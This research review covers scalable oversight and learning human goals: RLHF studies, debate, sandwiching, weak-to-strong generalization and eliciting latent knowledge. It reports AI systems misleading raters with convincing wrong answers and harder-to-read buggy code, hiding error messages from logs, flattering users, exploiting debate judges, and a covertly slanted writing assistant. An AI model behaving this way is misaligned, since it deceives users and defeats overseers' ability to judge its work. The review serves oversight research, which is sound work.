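There is disagreement about how often people misjudge work they couldn't do themselves. One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that people delegate such work all the time, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. Wentworth replied that most successful cases have another explanation. For instance, the buyer could have done the work, or the product is fairly standard and other experts hold its makers accountable.

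Wentworth's own example was his uncle in the septic business, who paid someone to write an app for keeping track of customers and got a mess. Another commenter objected that people don't need to know how to code to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, and his uncle had noticed, but Wentworth said people do need to know how to code to recognise a competent developer. The uncle's complaints would be good training data about speed, but they would contain nothing about whether the app stores customers' details safely, since he couldn't see that by clicking around.

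### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards approval from people who can't check everything. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness. In one, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a different small model wrote programs.

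For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

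After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Nobody told them whether the AI had produced an output before or after training.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
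| Stories, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the reward based on general preferences. The raters put in as much effort as before or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. When the model argued for a wrong answer after training, it invented better evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

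Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe serious problems with the story task in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and a later version, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training code had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the necessary passage for 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. Since neither network could work out the right answer, training could improve little besides how convincing the arguments sounded.

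They then gave both networks the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other reward model. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

Wen and colleagues replied that several popular training tools cut texts this way. They also said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people in a hurry can't check long documents either.

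People did accept more wrong answers after this training, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training has the same effect by default. None of these runs tested the case that matters most for a non-expert, where the AI has read the whole document and the rater hasn't. The original runs kept most or all of the story from both networks, and the corrected runs gave the story to both.

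Later evidence is consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. In a test about selling products, the trained model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched their own beliefs. A model trained on such preferences might well agree with the baker that a fixed price never changes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

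### Raters who see only part of the work

Even an expert rater can make mistakes when she sees only part of what the AI did. For example, a user who asks an AI to install software usually reads a log of its actions, and the AI may be able to keep error messages out of that log. Lang and colleagues analyse this case mathematically.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation works half the time and that a working one is worth 6 to the user. A failure she sees at once is worth −5, and one she discovers later is worth −7. If the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the AI hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it never tried.

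| What the AI does | Actual value | Value as she judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.4 |
| Installs, with errors shown | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, with errors hidden | −0.5 | 2.3 |

Training on her ratings favours the worst of the three. To prevent this, she would have to suspect a hidden failure at least 71 percent of the time when she sees an empty log.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The AI's work looks better than it is, so its ratings rise. An AI can also make the opposite mistake and sacrifice real value to show that it has done the work. They call this *overjustification* and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's results, leaving no time to plan the next step. An AI that attaches ten pages of reasoning to a one-page letter would be doing much the same.

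They prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever the behaviour that earns the best ratings differs from the behaviour that is really best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that she doesn't know how the AI tends to behave. A user who knew exactly how often this AI hides errors could allow for it.

One remedy is to model what the rater believes when she sees an empty log. In four small simulated tests, this led to the best behaviour in three, while standard training led to it in none. But such beliefs differ from person to person, and even a perfect model of them may not be enough. If a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the AI switched off error messages, her ratings can't show how much she minds the messages being off, however many ratings she gives.

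### Non-experts helped by the model they are judging

Raters who can't judge the work alone might manage it with help from an AI. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed, tests this with a model that knows more than the non-experts but is less reliable than experts:

1. The non-experts try to get dependable work out of the model. They can use it however they like, but they get no help from experts, not even from something an expert has written.
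2. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
3. Only then do experts check the work, and compare it with what they could have got from the model themselves.
4. The researchers improve the method and try again, until non-experts can succeed on the first attempt with no expert to check.

The second rule matters most for someone like the baker, who has to decide by herself when a contract is good enough to sign.

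*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, which used a simplified setup. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't.

One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each, which was too little time to read the whole story. Each group had five people and used 100 questions for each condition. The results leave out one person from each group who did better alone than the model, because the experiment needs participants who know less than the model.

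| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

So people and the model together did better than either alone. The people also became more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, slightly too high for their accuracy of 75 percent. When the group's vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81 percent of the time.

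Participants did well when they cross-examined the model. They asked for separate facts before asking for an answer, or asked about each option as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. The model was less useful for interpretive questions, such as what a story's message was, and it sometimes agreed with a participant's misunderstanding. These weaknesses matter more when someone asks for a speech than for a fact.

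An AI's help can also make a person's judgment worse. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that simple explanations from an AI generally made people trust it too much. People and AI also did worse together when the AI answered before the person had tried.

### Debate

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. This gives the judge two cases to compare, and the hope is that each AI will point out what is wrong with the other's. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

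*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, which collected 507 judgments over five experiments. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether commercial supersonic aircraft had ever flown. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with the wrong general view. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI that defended one of the two statements, which could be true or false.

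| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI defending one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows are statistically significant. The one in the third row isn't, although the paper presents it as evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions. The figures for debate are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being correct, which could be luck, since guessing would be right half the time. Debate clearly helped people who started out wrong, but it didn't make them reliable judges.

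AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority abandoned a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one.

Debate may also become less effective as the AIs become more capable. Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight in 2025. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but all four worked less often as the gap grew. Training with debate has also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that AIs trained with debate exploited errors in the reward less than AIs given ordinary training on AI feedback. In another study they cite, debaters got better at mathematics but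 also learned to exploit the judge. Such oversight methods remain experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says that no leading lab has been documented using them in production.

All these experiments use questions whose answers don't depend on the judge, such as whether supersonic airliners flew, and the debater who defends the truth can know it. Two AIs could debate in the same way whether page nine lets the mill raise its prices. If the baker followed the argument, she would pick the contract that suits her, and her choice would become good evidence of her goal. But the AIs couldn't settle by debate whether she can afford a price rise, because neither of them knows about her cafés. The argument may remind her to mention them, though the scores in these experiments don't measure whether debate prompts judges to supply such information.

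### Judging a goal in small pieces

Another way to help a non-expert is to break up the work and ask her only about the parts she can judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the judging among several experts when no single one can assess the whole. They mostly supply *complementary* labels, which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. The paper shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from many complementary labels and a few ordinary ones. Similarly, the baker could rule out any contract whose price could rise above what the cafés pay her, while a lawyer could rule out clauses that no court would enforce.

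*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a sandwiching test about a goal. A user with little technical knowledge makes a one-line request for a website, such as a recipe-sharing platform. The AI divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks about each in turn, mostly by offering options to choose or rank. The user can also say she doesn't care or doesn't know. After each group of questions, the AI sums up what it has learned and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it writes a full description of the website.

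To score the result, the researchers started from 37 real websites and had a language model write out the requirements of each. These served as the user's goal. The table shows the share of requirements that each AI's description met:

| Model | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
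| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54 percent is Gemini's gain over ordinary conversation, but Gemini did worse with ordinary conversation than with none. Compared with no conversation, the gain is 19 percent for Gemini and only 4 percent for Claude. GPT-5 is the strongest case, and its result is consistent with the idea that people can judge small decisions better than whole documents. The benefit also seemed to carry over to the finished product. When another model built the websites, an AI judge found that they met 66 percent of the requirements, compared with 34 percent without the questions.

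Here the right answer depends on the user, as it does for the baker. However, DeepSeek-R1 simulated the user in these tests and had the complete requirements in its prompt. A shop owner choosing between three ways for customers to log in has no complete list of requirements, and she may pick the option that sounds safest.

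## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate, sandwiching and small decisions all try to get better judgments from a non-expert. It may also be possible to train a good model on her bad judgments, if the model already understands what she was trying to judge.

Suppose the baker labels 200 contracts as safe or unsafe for a small buyer and gets a fifth of them wrong. A model that had never seen a contract could learn only from her labels. But a model that has read thousands of contracts and court rulings can probably already distinguish contracts that protect the buyer from those that don't. Her labels only have to indicate that she means this distinction, and labels that are right 80 percent of the time may be enough for that.

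Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked.

### A small model in the human's place

To measure how well this works, the researchers needed tasks with known answers and a supervisor that often gets them wrong, so they used a small language model as the supervisor.

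1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Because it is small, many of its labels are wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the *student*, on those labels. Nothing told the student which labels were wrong.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

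All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had been trained only to predict text. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60 percent right, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that reproduced the supervisor's verdict on every example would score 60 percent, so its PGR would be zero.

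### What the students recovered in 2023

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
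| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training through models of intermediate size: higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Reading the replies first: roughly 10 to 20 points higher |

Ordinary training rewards the student only for matching the weak labels. The confidence method also rewards it for keeping its own answer when that answer differs from the label. This method worked very well on most of the language tasks, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

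For chess, the researchers used the small model's labels to train a somewhat larger model, then used that model's labels to train the next, and so on up to the largest. In early trials, this method helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with preferences. None of the methods worked on every type of task.

GPT-4 was the strongest model in these experiments, so these 2023 figures are a starting point, not an estimate of what current models would recover. They may also overstate how well the method works, because text on the internet contains many correct answers to similar questions. To check this, the researchers took an image model that had previously never seen a label of any kind and trained it on labels from an older, weaker classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy. The student reached 64.2 percent, against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can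 use knowledge it never saw demonstrated, at least for recognising objects.

### Predicting what people prefer

The preference task is the closest of the three to learning a goal, and it had the worst results. It used the comparisons OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's reward models on. The student recovered only 10 percent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. If the supervisor were right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling model 75 percent, the student would be right 61.5 percent of the time.

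The student did better when it was first trained on the conversations and replies without labels showing which replies people preferred. When the researchers also stopped training at the best point, the PGR reached 30–40 percent. But they found that point by checking the student against the correct answers, which nobody would have in real use.

Burns and colleagues list why results differ between tasks as an open question. The reason may be that a language model already distinguishes a happy review from an angry one, whereas people's choices between replies depend on accuracy, length, tone and much else. The benefit of reading the replies first is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

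The "correct answer" in this task is the reply that a person chose. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict people's choices as well as a model trained directly on those choices, including the ones where a convincing mistake fooled people.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Consider the baker's 200 contracts again. She marks 40 of them wrongly, and there are two ways this could happen:

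| | Labels that fit "this protects the buyer" | Labels that fit "she would call this safe" |
|---|---|---|
| She was tired and slipped at random | 160 of 200 | No simple rule predicts her slips |
| She accepts any contract headed "Fixed price" | 160 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The supervisor's labels are 80 percent accurate whether she slips at random or always trusts a contract's heading, but the student learns something different in each case. If she slips at random, the student can match her 40 wrong labels only by memorising them. With enough contracts and not too much training, it will learn the true distinction and score well above 80 percent. If she always trusts the heading, the student can match every label with a short rule. Training then favours that rule, and the student makes the same mistakes she would on new contracts.

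Burns and colleagues saw this difference when they trained a simple classifier on top of a frozen model, using science questions. When the classifier could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it hardly improved on the supervisor. When they instead trained it on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it was much more accurate than those labels.

Another experiment made copying trivially easy by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's label. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method.

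Too much training can also hurt the student. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse before finishing its first pass through the data, because it was starting to learn the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that something similar can happen when a simple network labels data for a slightly more complex one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the gain.

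### Which errors the student inherits

Mathematical work since 2025 attributes the student's advantage mostly to the teacher's errors that the student fails to copy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected difference between the student's error and the teacher's depends on how far their predictions differ.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for one kind of student. Such a student can represent only certain functions, and it picks the one that comes closest to the teacher's labels. If error means average squared error and there is unlimited data, then

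teacher's error = *I* + *F*

student's error = *I* + *A*

Here *I* is the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent and therefore inherits. *F* is the part it can't represent and filters out, and *A* is the error it would make even with perfect labels. The student beats the teacher exactly when *F* is greater than *A*.

In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula gives those figures if *A* is 2 and the supervisors' error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it inherits the larger part, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than its supervisors' error.

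Two papers find that the gains can be large in *random feature networks*, simple networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only what comes after it. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that for certain targets, and under a simplifying statistical assumption, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold would reduce the student's a hundredfold. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the student's error can fall with more data at the best possible rate even when the teacher's error doesn't fall at all.

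These students are far simpler than language models, and the reason they succeed is discouraging for the baker's case. In the exact formula, the student benefits because it can't represent some of the teacher's mistakes. A large language model can easily represent the baker's belief that a contract headed "Fixed price" has a fixed price, so her mistake would belong to *I*.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

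If some weak labels are much more reliable than others, the student can train on the reliable ones alone. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to identify them. The network takes as input the numbers in the teacher's last layer at the end of the teacher's answer, which can contain signs of a mistake that don't show in the answer itself. It learns from questions with known answers, such as one set of multiple-choice questions, and then rates the teacher's labels on other sets. The student trains only on the highest-rated labels.

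These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the students:

| Student and test | Weak teacher | Student before training | After random weak labels | After trusted weak labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

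In the general knowledge tests, trusted labels were statistically as good as correct ones in five of eight teacher-student pairs, and better in one. About 98 percent of the labels that passed the filter were correct.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's score before training. This is a stricter test than PGR, the 2023 measure, which starts from the teacher's score. By PGR, OLMo2-13B had recovered 81 percent of the gap before training, because it already scored far higher than its teacher. By the stricter measure, training on random weak labels recovered 12 percent of the possible gain, and training on trusted labels recovered 96 percent.

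The method would be harder to use with a human teacher. Developers can't inspect the baker's thinking as they can a model's last layer, so they would have to predict when she is right from what they can observe, and someone would have to check a sample of her answers to find out where she is reliable. The small network also worked less well when the form of the task changed, such as from multiple choice to chess, so a sample of her answers about contracts may not show how well she judges letters.

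### Learning from weak criticism

A supervisor who can't label an answer correctly may still make a useful comment on it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a strong model answers, a weaker one criticises the answer, and the strong one revises it. The criticism can be as general as saying that a condition is missing. The daughter does something similar when she says that a draft of her speech sounds stiff.

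Without any training, this raised the strong model's score on a test of following instructions from 61.6 to 72.1 percent, and on difficult science questions from 50.5 to 52.0 percent. The researchers also reused comments that they knew had helped or harmed an answer, where they had such comments. These are the shares of tasks that the model got right at least once in 16 attempts:

| | No comment | The weak model's comments | A helpful comment reused | A harmful comment reused |
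|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 77.8% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| Science questions | 83.8% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 83.3% |

On the instructions, even a comment that had previously made an answer worse led to a much better score than no comment. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a second attempt, but the experiment did not test revision without a comment. On the science questions, the quality of the comment clearly mattered.

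The researchers then trained strong models to answer as if they had received good comments, so that the models would not need a critic later. The score for following instructions rose from 61.6 percent to a peak of 68.7 and stayed close to that. A different model's score on science questions rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 but ended at 39.3, a lasting gain of only 1.1 points. Nobody could tell when to stop training to keep the peak score without an answer key.

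The training also used an answer key to choose the comments, keeping one only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. For a speech, the daughter could say whether the revision was an improvement, but the filter would then depend on the judgment it was supposed to check.

### Choosing between several supervisors

The baker might also ask her accountant and another shop owner to mark contracts. By Li and Cai's formula, the person who makes the fewest mistakes should not always get the most weight, because a supervisor with many errors that the student filters out can be more valuable than one with a few errors that the student inherits. In a simulation, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were structured and 0.70 when they had no particular direction.

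Comparing the supervisors' answers isn't enough to determine how much weight each deserves. Li and Cai construct two situations that produce the same supervisor labels and the same trained students, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels. The number needed depends on how much remains unknown about the supervisors, not on how complex the student is, so a few may be enough. All their experiments use synthetic data, and the theory applies to fine-tuned language models only as a rough approximation.

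A lawyer could supply a few correct labels for contracts, but only the daughter can supply labels for a speech for her father, both the correct ones and the weak ones.

### Answering truthfully or predicting what the human would say

A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes is an example of a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes. In the report's example, an AI controls a building where people keep a diamond. The people watch the diamond on camera and approve plans after which the camera still shows it. Some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. An AI that correctly predicts the false picture must have worked out internally that the camera will be wrong.

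The researchers want to train a part of the AI, the *reporter*, to answer questions about what is really happening. People can train it only on simple cases in which they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly:

- A *direct translator* expresses what the AI has worked out in terms people understand. In the complicated case, it reports that the diamond is gone.
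- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the same pictures. It reports that the diamond is safe.

Suppose the baker trains a reporter on one-page contracts that she can check. On these, the translator and the simulator both give the correct answer about whether the mill can raise its price. On a long contract with an adjustment clause on page nine, the translator answers yes, but the simulator answers no, as the baker would, because she would have stopped reading at the heading.

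If she makes even one mistake in the training answers, the simulator fits them better because it predicts the mistake. Training the AI to prefer simple reporters may not help either. Christiano and colleagues describe a toy world made of tiny cells. The AI tracks each cell, while people think in terms of objects made of many cells. The translator has to store the full pattern of every object, while the simulator needs only people's rules about how objects behave, so if the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler.

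This argument shows only that training could produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, but they think it plausible that a reporter trained on simple cases would answer honestly in harder ones. The 2023 experiments give some support to this view. The students' answers were usually closer to the truth than their supervisors' labels, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

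But those students had never practised imitating small language models, whereas they had practised imitating people throughout their training. A model that has read millions of people's opinions can predict a non-expert's mistake about a contract far more easily than a small model's mistake in a grammar puzzle. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose testing whether results are similar when young schoolchildren supervise the strongest models. They also trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, and these models became no better at the hardest puzzles. According to Jin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that strong models can behave well on questions their weak supervisor understands but remain misaligned on those it doesn't.

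When an AI has to learn a goal, predicting what the human would say is sometimes nearly right. This is so when the AI wants to know whether the baker would pay 3 percent more for a price that never changes, because the answer depends on her. But if she asks whether the mill can raise its price, predicting her answer is wrong, because that depends on the contract. When she marks a contract as safe, she combines both kinds of answer, so a wrong label doesn't show which of the two was mistaken.

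For this reason, Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers that people can understand. They say that questions about how good an action's consequences are fall far outside this scope. They hope that, given truthful answers about concrete events, people can judge the consequences themselves, as the baker could by comparing her bills under two contracts.

### When no answer key exists for what one person wants

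All the experiments above depend on an answer key, whether to train the weak supervisor, measure the ceiling or filter the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also checked their students against correct answers many times while improving their methods, though they held out the largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. For the daughter's speech, the answer key would be the speech she would choose if she understood every option and how the guests would react. Nobody has that speech, so nobody can compute how much of the gap an AI has recovered for her.

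A student can also mistake an unusual wish for a labeling error. It can overrule a bad label because it already has a clear idea of the right answer, but its idea of a good retirement speech is probably what most people would like, even if the supervisor wants something different.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the family likes jokes, as most people do, and a 5 percent chance that it hates them. The daughter marks ten drafts as good or bad. Eight of her marks fit both possibilities, and two fit only a family that hates jokes.

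| How often the AI assumes she marks a draft wrongly | Probability that the family hates jokes |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 81% |
| 3 times in 10 | 22% |

With the second assumption, the AI keeps the jokes, and she would have to mark two more such drafts before it stopped. The less reliable the AI assumes she is, the more it relies on what other people like. That helps when she misjudges what a clause does, but it would also override her when she is right about her father. The confidence method could have the same effect, since it rewards the student for keeping its own verdict.

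None of these experiments tests how often this happens, because they score every student against answers that are the same for all users. Burns and colleagues say their plan for aligning future systems assumes that the concept they want, such as honesty, comes naturally to the model, and that they needn't first settle hard questions about human values. The first assumption is plausible for honesty and for whether a clause lets the mill raise its price, because much text uses those concepts in the same way, but it doesn't apply to a family joke that nobody has written down.

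Researchers could test this directly by adding random mistakes to labels from people whose wishes are known to differ from the popular ones. They could then count how many mistakes the student corrects and how many unusual wishes it discards.

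## When the human has not yet settled on a goal

That test would need people who already know what they want. The daughter may have no view about some parts of her speech until she reads a draft and has to choose. Most methods so far assume that a goal exists before the AI starts looking for it, as the photograph did in the picture study. Christiano doubted that "what the human wants" is well defined, and psychologists have collected evidence for a similar doubt since the late 1960s.

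### Two questions with opposite answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, describe a game they ran on the balcony of a Las Vegas casino, where people played with their own money. Players first chose between two bets, many times over. Later they saw each bet by itself and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. This is one of the pairs:

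| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | +9 chips |

If people look up how much they like each bet, they should put the higher price on the one they chose. Across 53 completed games, players chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 percent) they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet in only 25 of 255 cases (10 percent), so carelessness alone is a poor explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust it enough for the odds. When people choose between bets, the prize has less influence.

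Someone who does this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prices the long shot at 20 chips and the safer bet at 10, but prefers the safer one. She should be willing to buy the long shot for 20, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for 10. People may not feel that anything is wrong. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen one bet three times and priced the other higher three times. When asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

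Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) recounts how two economists set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals, controlled for 13 possible flaws, and still found them. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, at least if the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

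The effect isn't limited to gambling. In one study he describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent of them would choose the programme that saved more lives.

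The baker could likewise choose one contract when an AI asks which of two she would sign, but put a higher value on the other when it asks how much each is worth to her. Asking more questions of either kind wouldn't settle which one she prefers, because the inconsistency is systematic and wouldn't average out.

### Graders who change their standards

A user may also be unable to set a standard for a model's work before seeing some of it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In its study, nine developers tried a tool that helps people write automatic tests for a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The developers marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for tests that agreed with their marks.

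Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

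Developers could also mean different things by the same words. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should leave out Nike altogether if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike", while another just wanted the symbol removed. The tool wrote the same test for both, which checked for the symbol. The first developer worked out the stricter meaning only after grading several outputs.

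It is hard to tell from this whether the developers were discovering their standards or making them up. Seven of them had the tool suggest criteria before they marked anything, and eight of the nine were pleased to find that its suggestions reflected what they wanted. They may have recognised their own standards or adopted reasonable ones that the tool suggested. The developers also had at most 40 minutes for the task. The researchers suspect that more time wouldn't have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs, but they didn't test this.

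*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about criteria from experts, ordinary users and language models. As the people reviewed outputs and wrote new criteria, some of their earlier themes became less common. This change may be partly genuine and partly a response to the particular outputs they saw, which may have narrowed their attention. If the daughter reads three speeches that are all too long, she may come to think that length matters most.

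### Writers who take on a model's opinions

A draft can also change what people think about its subject. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good when it helped one group of writers, and that it is bad when it helped the other.

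People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Convenience explains some of this, but most people didn't just accept what the assistant wrote. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 percent unchanged from the assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. These effects are small by the usual standards, and the survey came in the same session, so we don't know how long they lasted.

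Most people noticed neither the slant nor its influence:

| | Assistant agreed with the writer | Assistant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced | 10% | 30% |
| Thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

The slant showed in people's posts from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant didn't gradually convince people with arguments. They suggest that the assistant interrupted people's thinking, and that people may then have inferred their opinions from what they had just written.

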